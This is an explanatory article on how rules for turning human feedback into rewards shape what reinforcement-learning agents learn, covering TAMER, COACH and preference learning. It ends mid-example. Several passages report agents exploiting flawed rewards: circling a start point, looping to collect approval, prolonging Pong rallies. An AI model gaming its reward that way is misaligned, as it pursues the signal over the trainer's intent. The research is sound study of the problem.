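# How the processing of human feedback into rewards changes what an agent learns

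## How human judgements are turned into rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. Traditionally, an engineer writes the formula for the reward. The formula is easy to write for chess, where the rules define a win, but hard to write for tidying a kitchen or answering a question politely.

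Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the reward formula with people's judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists binary critiques, numerical ratings, comparisons, corrections and comments in ordinary language among the forms these judgements can take. An engineer must then choose a conversion rule, meaning any rule that turns the recorded feedback into the numerical rewards on which the agent trains. Different rules applied to the same feedback can produce agents that behave differently.

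### One thumbs-up, three rewards

Suppose a household robot does a job in ten steps. While its owner reaches for her phone, it drives two steps back towards its dock, and then she presses thumbs-up. The log holds twelve steps and one label. An engineer who counts a thumbs-up as +1 could assign all of it to the tenth step, because that step finished the job, or assign 0.1 to each of the ten working steps. He could also assign it to the last step before the click, which is simplest to program but rewards the robot for driving to the dock.

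All three rules hand out the same total. The sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task, from start to end) is the return, and here it is 1 in each case. Training usually discounts later rewards, though. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose that in a second run the robot finishes the same job in five steps and again gets its thumbs-up two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows.

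| Rule for the thumbs-up | Ten-step run | Five-step run |
|---|---|---|
| +1 on the step that finishes the job | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| +1 split equally over the working steps | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| +1 on the step just before the click | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 on every working step | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The bottom row shows the equal split if the engineer, having looked only at ten-step runs, hard-codes the reward for each step as 0.1. This doesn't change the rewards for the ten-step run, but it halves the total for the five-step run, so the slower run gets the higher total. Although the owner liked both runs equally, an agent trained on these rewards would learn to take more steps.

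No owner can watch the thousands of runs that training needs, so engineers commonly fit a reward model, a model trained on human feedback to predict a reward for new behaviour. If each click is credited to the step just before it, the reward model would assign a high value to driving towards the dock, whether or not the robot had done any work first.

### From comparisons to scores

People find it hard to rate behaviour consistently with numbers. Kaufmann and colleagues report that choosing the better of two behaviours is generally easier than rating one, and comparisons have become the usual form of feedback for training language models. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes two stages of training. Developers first train a reward model on the pooled choices of many crowdworkers, so that it can score any piece of text,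 and then train the language model to produce text with high scores.

In the second stage developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, which is normally the same model as it stood before this stage. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

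average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

where β sets the price of moving away.

A choice between two things is not a score, and the standard bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each option has a score R and that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people really made come out as probable as possible, or, what amounts to the same thing, minimising the loss

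loss = −Σ log P(chosen option preferred to rejected option)

over all recorded comparisons. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula puts the chance of a choice for A at 73%. The loss on that comparison is 0.31 if the person did choose A and 1.31 if she chose B.

Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% prediction and the same loss as scores of 2 and 1, because the formula uses only the difference. Comparisons therefore determine scores only up to an added constant. They do carry information about scale, since scores of 4 and 2 would predict 88%, but that information comes entirely from people's inconsistency. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that if people always chose the option with the higher return, no number of comparisons could distinguish a reward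 from twice that reward. They also stress that recovering the scale depends heavily on the exact form of the assumed noise, which nobody knows for real people.

The constant needs more care when people compare segments of behaviour but the reward model scores single steps. The usual assumption is that people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond instead to regret, how far a segment falls short of what the best policy would have achieved from the same start. Under the usual assumption, adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the return of an n-step segment by nc. The difference between two segments of equal length therefore stays the same, and the model fits the data exactly as well as before. If one segment is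 m steps longer than the other, the difference changes by mc, so the comparison does carry information about c. Skalse and colleagues showed that unlimited noisy comparisons among fragments of every length, including single steps and empty fragments, would determine the reward of every possible step. But real datasets are finite, and experimenters often show people clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues define their data as comparisons between segments of equal length.

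### Where the engineer's choices enter

Most of the decisions made in converting judgements into rewards are not visible in the finished training data. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system by Huang and colleagues (2023) in which people label single actions as good, bad, achieving the goal or failing permanently. The designers assigned a number to each class and fitted a reward model to those numbers by regression. The labels don't show how many ordinary bad actions equal one permanent failure, so the designers settled this when they chose the numbers. Designers must also decide how to record a comparison when a person cannot choose. Many record a tie as half a choice for each side, which pulls the two scores together. If the person can mark the pair "incomparable", designers usually remove it from the data, which leaves the scores where other comparisons put them.

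A label can cover a whole episode or a single step. A person who judges a whole episode can see the context, but the label doesn't show which step earned it. Labelling each step is tedious, but the labels are much easier to learn from. Steps that nobody labelled also need a reward value. Giving them zero works as a punishment if the labelled steps average 0.8, even though zero looks neutral.

Reinforcement learning ordinarily adds up the scores for each step, but a designer scoring a written proof may prefer to multiply them or keep only the lowest, because one false step ruins the whole proof. Designers also often rescale scores before training. The labels come from many people who disagree, and averaging them, taking the majority or modelling each person separately can produce different rewards from the same labels. Lambert and colleagues see a tension between the origins of reinforcement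 learning and its use with human feedback. Its mathematics comes from control problems, where a given action in a given situation has one fixed reward, whereas human preferences change over time and a single function has to represent many people's preferences.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Some of these choices make no difference to which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the policy with the highest expected return keeps its place. (With a KL penalty in the objective this no longer holds, because larger scores outweigh a penalty of unchanged size.)

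A less obvious kind of harmless change came out of reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Shaping had a bad record. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching a goal some way to the right. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right. A move right now earns 2 points and a move back left loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point per round trip. Without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal without penalising it for driving away, and found it circling the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

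The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the bicycle track, with γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, shaping still adds 3 points for a move right but now subtracts 3 for a move left. These cancel over a round trip, so the agent loses 2 points, as it did before any shaping.

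The general proof is a matter of cancellation. Along an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the added terms is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

since each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If terminal states, the ones that end an episode, have potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends on where the episode began and on nothing the agent did. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best one stays best, and so do the near-best ones in their order.

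Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form can make a worse policy look optimal in some environment. Such a reward may well do no harm in a particular environment, but the engineer has no guarantee of that without further assumptions about the environment.

Shaping rewards with a potential leaves the best policy unchanged but still affects learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several standard algorithms, it produces the same updates as starting the agent with different initial estimates of how good each action is. A good potential speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, and the effect may still be visible in an agent whose training stops early.

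### Why a constant on every step rewards long or short episodes

Adding the same constant to every reward sounds even more innocent than shaping. Take an episode of T steps with undiscounted return G. Adding c to each step gives

(r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = G + cT

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds cT to the return of an episode with T steps. If all episodes have the same length, every return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If the agent's behaviour affects the length, the extra term favours longer episodes when c is positive and shorter ones when c is negative. For example, a five-step run with return 10 and an eight-step run with return 8 end up with returns of 10 + 5c and 8 + 8c, so the longer run, which was originally worse, has the higher return once c exceeds two thirds. Discounting reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because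 the extra term becomes c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which still grows in magnitude with T, towards a limit of c/(1 − γ).

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of harmless shaping, because setting the potential of every state to −c/(1 − γ) makes F equal to c on every step. In a task that does end, the terminal state must have potential zero, so F on the last step is c/(1 − γ), the value of receiving c for ever. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, that final bonus is 10. An engineer who adds 1 to every step, including the last, makes the final bonus 9 points too small, which gives the agent a reason to delay the end of the episode.

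Choices that look cosmetic can introduce such constants. Suppose people mark each step as good or bad, and one engineer records the marks as 1 and 0 while another records them as +1 and −1. The second scheme doubles the first scheme's rewards, which is harmless, but then subtracts 1 from every step, which can change which run scores higher. A ten-step run with six good steps and four bad ones scores 6 under the first scheme and 2 under the second, while a five-step run with no mistakes scores 5 under both.

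The problem is worse for reward models fitted to comparisons, because nobody chose the constant. Knox and colleagues proved that when trajectories of different lengths are possible from the same state, preferences based on partial return are not guaranteed to identify a reward with the correct optimal policies. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows a similar problem when an engineer uses an estimated advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation) as a reward. The leftover constant is arbitrary and can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. The paper proposes treating a finished episode as continuing forever in a state with zero reward. A clip that ends early then contains steps whose reward is fixed at zero, so comparing it with a clip that keeps running gives information about the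 constant c.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows this effect in trained agents. It tested all-positive, all-negative and neutral versions of an algorithm that derives rewards from an expert's demonstrations. With all-positive rewards, agents failed to learn the task in every environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. All-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In an environment with several ways to end, they led to shorter episodes and fewer successes than neutral rewards, because some agents ended the episode without completing the task. These rewards came from demonstrations rather than labels, but episode length affects total reward in the same way for both.

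The middle result can mislead, because an agent can score well when the bias happens to favour the behaviour the task rewards. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tasks, includes two designed to detect this. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state, which ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a learning algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does well on the second and badly on the first.

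Some designers use the effect on purpose. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), which fits reward models as decision trees, forced all rewards to be negative on a task where ending usually meant success, so that the agent had no reason to prolong the episode. On two tasks of fixed length, it used positive rewards and called the choice arbitrary, as the formula implies.

### What "sensitive" can mean

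A claim that the rule for converting judgements into rewards affects what an agent learns may be about the fitted reward, the ranking of behaviours or the trained policy. Evidence about one does not apply to the others.

Errors in processing feedback are easiest to measure in the fitted reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how far an inferred reward goes wrong when the assumed model of human behaviour is slightly wrong. Their data were demonstrations, but the same question applies to rules that turn labels into rewards. They proved that for tasks with continuous actions there is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. This is an adversarial case, because the person departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset.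 Under a smoothness condition that they consider reasonable, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small modelling errors based on natural human biases did not lead to large reward errors. These results are somewhat reassuring, since a rule that assigns every label a slightly wrong number is more like a natural bias than the adversarial case.

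The numbers in a reward can change a great deal without changing the rank of any policy, as they do under shaping, so a useful distance between two rewards has to ignore such changes. Two conversion rules can also give the same best policy but rank the others differently. Suppose three policies have expected returns of 10, 9 and 1 under one rule and 10, 1 and 9 under another. The first policy is best in both cases, but a training run that never finds it will settle on the second policy in one case and the third in the other. Skalse and colleagues argue for preserving the whole order of policies where possible, because practical algorithms often fail to find the optimum.

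The trained policy depends on all of this and also on the algorithm, the length of training, the KL penalty and which behaviours the agent tried. The policy can change even when the reward still ranks behaviours in the same order. For example, a shaped reward can help a slow learner reach the goal before the training budget runs out. The policy can also stay the same if the ranking changes only among behaviours the agent never attempts. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the reward model learns from people's comparisons to compare behaviours, but the agent then uses it as a target to maximise, so a reward model that fits the comparisons well may still yield a poor policy.

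A policy's performance in one environment doesn't show how well its reward will work in another. The dynamics of some environments turn a small difference between two rewards into a large difference in results, so Hong and colleagues measured error in the reward itself. Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem can be severe for rewards inferred from a demonstrator's policy. If the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, the demonstrations don't constrain the action's expected reward wherever the new environment responds to it differently.

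## Button presses read as reward or as advantage

Even when human feedback is only a button press, the engineer has to decide what it means. The engineer can treat it as a reward, whose total the agent should maximize, or as a judgment of how the last action compared with what the agent usually does, which makes it an estimate of advantage. The two readings call for different training rules, and with the wrong rule an agent can learn to run in circles, or drop a behaviour just after its trainer has praised it.

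### TAMER and the delay before a press

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent uses these presses to fit a model Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

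The agent doesn't add up predicted signals over future steps, so its discount factor is effectively 0. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered a move's long-term effects before pressing a key, so the press labels the move directly and the agent doesn't need to look ahead.

Reaction time complicates this, because a fast agent may have taken several more actions before the key goes down. TAMER assumes that each press is aimed at a single step but that nobody knows which. A probability density f describes how far presses lag behind the events that prompt them. If a step began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its credit is

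cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

Each step's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step, and the credits of all steps add up to 1. In one of their tasks, Knox and Stone treated every response delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely, and the agent took a new action about every 0.15 seconds. If a press comes exactly at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

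The model is linear, with weights w on a list of features φᵢ that describe step i. A press of value h changes the weights as follows:

error = h − w · Σ cᵢφᵢ

w ← w + step size × error × Σ cᵢφᵢ

The prediction for the credited mixture of steps therefore moves towards h. If the trainer doesn't press a button, the weights don't change, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. The rule corrects for reaction time but not for longer distractions, such as the household robot's owner reaching for her phone.

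Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 66 lines on average. The self-taught programs in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared at most five by then, although the best reached hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. Another 19 people trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Those agents did better than a well-tuned standard algorithm for the first five episodes and about equally well afterwards.

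### Why a generous trainer's agent avoids the goal

Engineers who write a reward formula rarely set the discount factor below 0.9. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that engineers whose agents learned from human button presses had tended to set it lower, often to 0.7 or 0.75. They attributed this to trainers giving more positive than negative reward. Of 46 people who had trained agents in earlier studies, 45 gave more positive reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment.

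Suppose a trainer's presses average +0.5 per step wherever the agent goes, while reaching the goal earns +1 and ends the episode. An agent next to the goal can take the +1, or it can turn back and wander for ever, which is worth

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ)

Looping is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), which is more than the goal's +1 when γ exceeds 0.5, so the agent then avoids the goal. The threshold is the same from further away. An agent k steps from the goal earns 0.5 on each of the first k − 1 steps under either plan, and then the choice is again between +1 and 0.5/(1 − γ), with the same discount on both. Looping is worth 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. A trainer whose key adds 1 per press would therefore need more than 50 presses to make the goal worth reaching at γ = 0.99, and no number of presses would be enough at γ = 1.

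Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. A trainer's generosity acts much like a positive constant added to the reward at every step, which favours long episodes. One repeatable loop with a positive total reward is enough to cause the problem, even if she isn't generous elsewhere.

In the first of six experiments on the problem, they froze the reward models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers and trained new agents on each at 15 discount factors. At γ = 1, the agents failed to reach the goal within the 400-step limit on all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 they failed on 18. Yet on every model, agents collected more predicted approval at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. But the trainers had been watching agents that didn't look ahead, and might have pressed the buttons differently for agents that did.

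In the second experiment, people therefore trained agents live at the discount factor being tested. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The experimenters randomly assigned them to one of five discount factors and kept 42 usable sessions. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant at 0.9 and 1, but not at 0.7. Of the 42 fitted reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

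The goal is unattractive only because reaching it stops the approval. In the third experiment, reaching the water sent the robot back to the start, and later rewards still counted. In the worked example, an agent that keeps returning to the goal would then earn +0.5 on most steps and +1 on the rest, which is better than +0.5 on every step at any discount factor above 0. In 107 usable sessions, success was about equally common at all four discount factors below 1.

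Agents that looked further ahead were better at finding a new route when their usual one was blocked. Knox and Stone tested this by taking the successfully trained agents and blocking their usual route two cells short of the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way to the goal. At γ = 0.9 only 1 of 14 did, and at lower values none did. An agent that has learned that the goal is valuable can plan a new route, but one that has learned only which move its trainer likes in each cell has no basis for choosing another when that move becomes impossible.

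Those agents recalculated the value of every state about 40 times per step, which is impractical in a large task. When agents mostly updated the states near their current position, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. The values all start at zero, so positive presses give visited states higher values than unvisited ones, and the agent stays where it is. Results were similar for the frozen Mountain Car models, where removing the end of the episode helped at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, but performance was still poor above 0.9.

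A trainer can avoid the loops by giving only punishment. The last experiment tested a task where this fails. It added a pit closer to the start than the goal was, so an agent receiving only punishment would do best to jump in. Full recalculation in the version without endings again did best. In the version with endings, agents that recalculated everything reached the goal less reliably than those using the cruder method. Knox and Stone suspected that the cruder planners were worse at finding the rewarding loops. For practical applications, they recommended that agents maximise only the immediate signal, as TAMER does.

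### COACH and the trainer's changing standard

TAMER still assumes that the trainer's signal depends only on the situation and the action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by having people train a virtual dog. Participants had to teach it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every move, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

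The experimenters had in fact fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two episodes, one group of participants saw it walk straight through the green squares, a second saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third and last episode, every group saw it take the same roundabout route. The experimenters compared the groups' feedback on the first move of that episode.

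| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on the same move |
|---|---|
| Worse than the roundabout route | +9.8 |
| The roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Better than the roundabout route | −10.8 |

The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ from each other. The dog's earlier behavior therefore affected whether people praised or punished the same move.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that advantage is a better model of such feedback than reward. For a policy π,

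A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and V is the expected return from following π all along. Take three actions worth 1, 2 and 3. While the agent nearly always chooses the worst, the middle one has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent has learned to choose the best, the same middle action has an advantage of about −1. Meanwhile the advantage of the best action shrinks from 2 towards 0 as the agent adopts it. Animal trainers follow the same pattern on purpose when they reward a rough attempt early on and later stop rewarding it.

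Their algorithm is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It has no reward model, and each piece of feedback f changes the parameters θ of the policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is a step size, π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and the gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for frequent actions receiving more feedback. A standard theorem guarantees that these updates lead to a local maximum of expected return if f equals, on average, Q(s, a) minus a quantity that is the same for every action in that state. Advantage meets this condition because it is Q(s, a) minus V(s).

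The dog data don't fit advantage exactly. When a dog that always takes the roundabout route takes it again, it does no better or worse than usual, so the advantage of that move is 0, yet people gave it −18.3. They seem to have judged the dog by a stricter standard than its current behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH, treats human feedback as an unbiased estimate of advantage, but this result suggests that it is biased. The bias may be harmless, because the theorem allows subtracting any standard that the trainer applies equally to every action in a given state.

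In live training, COACH also has to account for the trainer's reaction delay. On a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, MacGlashan and colleagues shifted each press back by six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. They then spread it over earlier steps through an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which each action's weight is multiplied by λ at every step. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, so an action's weight fell to about a third within 0.7 seconds. A separate +4 button, which let the trainer reward a whole sequence of behaviour, used λ = 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier kept more than 80% of its weight.

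### When each reading fails

On that robot, a TurtleBot with a camera, MacGlashan and colleagues found a case where praise made TAMER abandon the behaviour being praised. They used many rapid rewards to train the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward.

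The rapid presses had added up to a high predicted signal for staying. Suppose, for illustration, that the prediction was 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A press worth 1 is lower than predicted, so it pulls the prediction for staying down towards 1, and the robot drives off once that prediction falls below 3. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive press makes staying more likely.

COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three and failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. But the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, which is the style of teaching COACH was designed for.

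A simulation compared the methods more evenly and added Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-term value of each action (here with γ = 0.99). The agents had to cross a small grid while avoiding certain cells, and a program gave feedback in three styles. Each combination of method and feedback style ran 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
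| +5 at the goal, −1 in cells to avoid | learned the task | could fail to learn | poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| As above, but also +1 for each correct action | failed | best | nearly as good |
| Advantage under the current policy | mostly poor; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | best |

Q-learning failed in the second row because of the same loop problem. A step forward earned +1 and a step back earned 0, so an agent that shuttled between two cells averaged +0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, shuttling forever gives a discounted return of about 50, ten times the reward at the goal.

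Each method did best on the feedback it was designed for, and COACH handled the other kinds better than the other methods did. The simulation can't show which kind people give. It also used a simplified version of TAMER. The original moves its prediction towards each press, but the simulated version only added a fraction of each press to a running total. A small positive press therefore couldn't lower an action's value in the simulation, so the failures in the third row must have a different cause from the one on the robot.

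The two readings differ less when the agent doesn't plan ahead. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. If the presses all referred to one fixed policy, an agent that picked the action with the highest predicted press would make the same choices under either reading. The choices can differ when the policy changes and old presses no longer match the trainer's current standard, or when the agent adds presses up over time.

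Reading presses as reward therefore makes most sense when they mark outcomes that matter regardless of how well the agent usually performs, and when ending an episode doesn't cut off a steady flow of approval. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge earlier successes with this reading, including the control of a prosthetic arm. Reading presses as advantage suits a trainer who corrects an agent step by step. However, the agent then learns which actions to prefer but may not learn the goal, which could leave it as helpless as the short-sighted robots were when the route was blocked.

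### Do trainers adapt to the agent?

People change how they give feedback. In the grid experiment with endings, all ten trainers at γ = 0 gave more positive than negative reward, while most trainers at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 gave more negative than positive. The experimenters assigned the discount factors at random, so the agents' behaviour probably caused this difference. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. When Knox and Stone removed the endings, the link between the discount factor and the balance of positive and negative reward largely disappeared.

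Adaptation didn't solve the problem, since half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still left a loop in the reward model that yielded net positive reward. But because trainers adapt to the algorithm, presses recorded with one algorithm may not reliably predict what the same people would give another.

Trainers also tend to press less as training goes on. That could be because the agent has less left to improve, as the advantage reading implies, or because the trainers are tired. The dog study avoids this ambiguity by comparing groups at the same point in training.

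COACH also needs trainers who can work out the agent's current policy from its behavior, because they can't see the policy directly. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback more than how users can judge whether their feedback improved a policy. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) endorses the advantage reading based on the 2017 results.

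### Two buttons or a scale from 0 to 10

A trainer with two buttons can't easily show that one good action is better than another. A trainer with a numerical scale can, but researchers have often avoided scales because people use them inconsistently. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) measured this inconsistency by showing 90 crowdworkers 200 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The workers weren't told that the second hundred clips repeated the first. Half of them marked each clip good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10.

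Workers with two options gave the same answer to a repeated clip 76% of the time. Those with the scale repeated their exact number only 25% of the time, but came within one point 58% of the time and within two points 78% of the time. Even with the two-point allowance, chance agreement is lower on the scale than with two buttons. Numbers chosen uniformly at random would fall within two points of each other about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random presses of two buttons matching.

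Feedback also drifted, although the robot behaved identically in both halves. Average feedback rose noticeably for 48 workers and fell for 26, whereas rising standards alone should have lowered most averages. Yu and colleagues also compared how well button presses and ratings tracked the quantities that feedback is assumed to represent in TAMER and COACH, and found no significant difference for either algorithm.

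They then held the ratings fixed and varied the conversion rule. From each person's 0-to-10 ratings they trained separate TAMER agents under four rules:

- subtract 5 from every rating;
- count ratings above 5 as good and the rest as bad;
- count ratings above the person's recent average as good and the rest as bad;
- apply a new method called STEADY.

The subtraction is there because TAMER does badly when all ratings are positive, even though it doesn't look ahead. This is probably because its predictions start at zero, so an action rated 2 out of 10 looks better than an unrated one.

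STEADY sorts each new rating from a person into a positive or a negative group, choosing the one that keeps the two groups furthest apart, and then weights the rating by its position within its group. On a real-robot task where scores could range from −50 to 14, agents trained this way scored 5.0 to 6.1 points higher than agents trained on the same people's ratings under the other three rules. They also scored 4.2 points higher than agents trained on other workers' good-or-bad labels. By those figures, the three simpler rules did slightly worse than the good-or-bad labels, so the extra detail in the ratings helped only with STEADY's conversion.

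Other recent work asks people for different kinds of feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated a fixed set of recorded segments, so the agent's policy couldn't change while they were judging it. The paper reports that its method for learning from ratings remained effective despite the variability of real people's feedback. In *CueLearner* (2025), the trainer chooses from a short list how an action should change. The paper argues that this feedback is more informative than a score and still easy to give.

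## Comparisons of video clips explained by total reward or by regret

People can compare clips without scoring them, but the agent still needs a reward for every step. The usual rule for converting people's choices into rewards assumes that they judge a clip by its partial return, while another assumes that they judge it by its regret. The two rules can produce different rewards from the same choices.

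### Finding step rewards that explain the choices

Much of the later work on learning from comparisons follows the method of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between clips one to two seconds long. While the agent acted and learned from the reward model's current predictions, the system sent pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour to a person and trained the reward model on all the choices collected so far. Most of the judges were contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per comparison.

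The reward model gives each step a number r̂. The Bradley-Terry model is then applied to the clip totals:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(Σ r̂ over clip 1 − Σ r̂ over clip 2)

People compare whole clips rather than label individual steps. If falls appear in many rejected clips and few chosen ones, the fitting procedure lowers the reward for falling, because that makes the recorded choices more probable.

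In simulated robotics, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task came close to matching ones trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Q*bert the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro the agent did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score. An agent exploring at random seldom passes another car, so it can learn little from the score, but the contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing. They seem to have considered what was likely to happen after a clip as well as the reward earned during it.

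The method counts a tie as half a preference for each clip and drops incomparable pairs, as is usual. It doesn't discount rewards within a clip, so a fall counts the same in the first frame as in the last. Christiano and colleagues say that discounting would also have been reasonable.

They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Suppose the reward model scores one clip 10 points higher and the person picks the other. The assumption reduces the loss for that comparison from 10 to 3, so one careless answer has less influence on the rewards. Knox and colleagues later fitted the share of random answers to their data instead of fixing it, and found that including it didn't improve predictions.

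Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. They considered this particularly appropriate because the comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every reward. The rescaling therefore sets that constant.

They removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, using preferences from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true total reward.

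- When all the comparisons came from the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.
- On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much less well than comparing the same number of clips. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame.
- Fitting the reward model to the true total of each clip, rather than to comparisons, worked much worse on the robot tasks. The likely reason is that the totals varied so widely in scale. On Atari, where the rewards had been reduced to little more than their sign, neither version was consistently better.
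- Choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most was worse than choosing pairs at random in some tasks.

The third result is surprising because a true total contains more information than a choice between two clips. But the program chose between clips by adding up their rewards, as the conversion rule assumes, so these experiments can't show whether people choose this way.

### Judging a clip by its regret

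Knox and colleagues argue that people don't. Their alternative uses V*(s), the return that the best possible policy would get from state s onwards. In a task without chance or discounting, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

and the probability of a choice is

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Regret is zero if every action in the clip was the best available, and positive otherwise.

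Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. Two clips of three steps each start 5 steps from the goal. In one, the agent walks straight towards the goal and ends 2 steps away, while in the other it wanders and ends 6 steps away.

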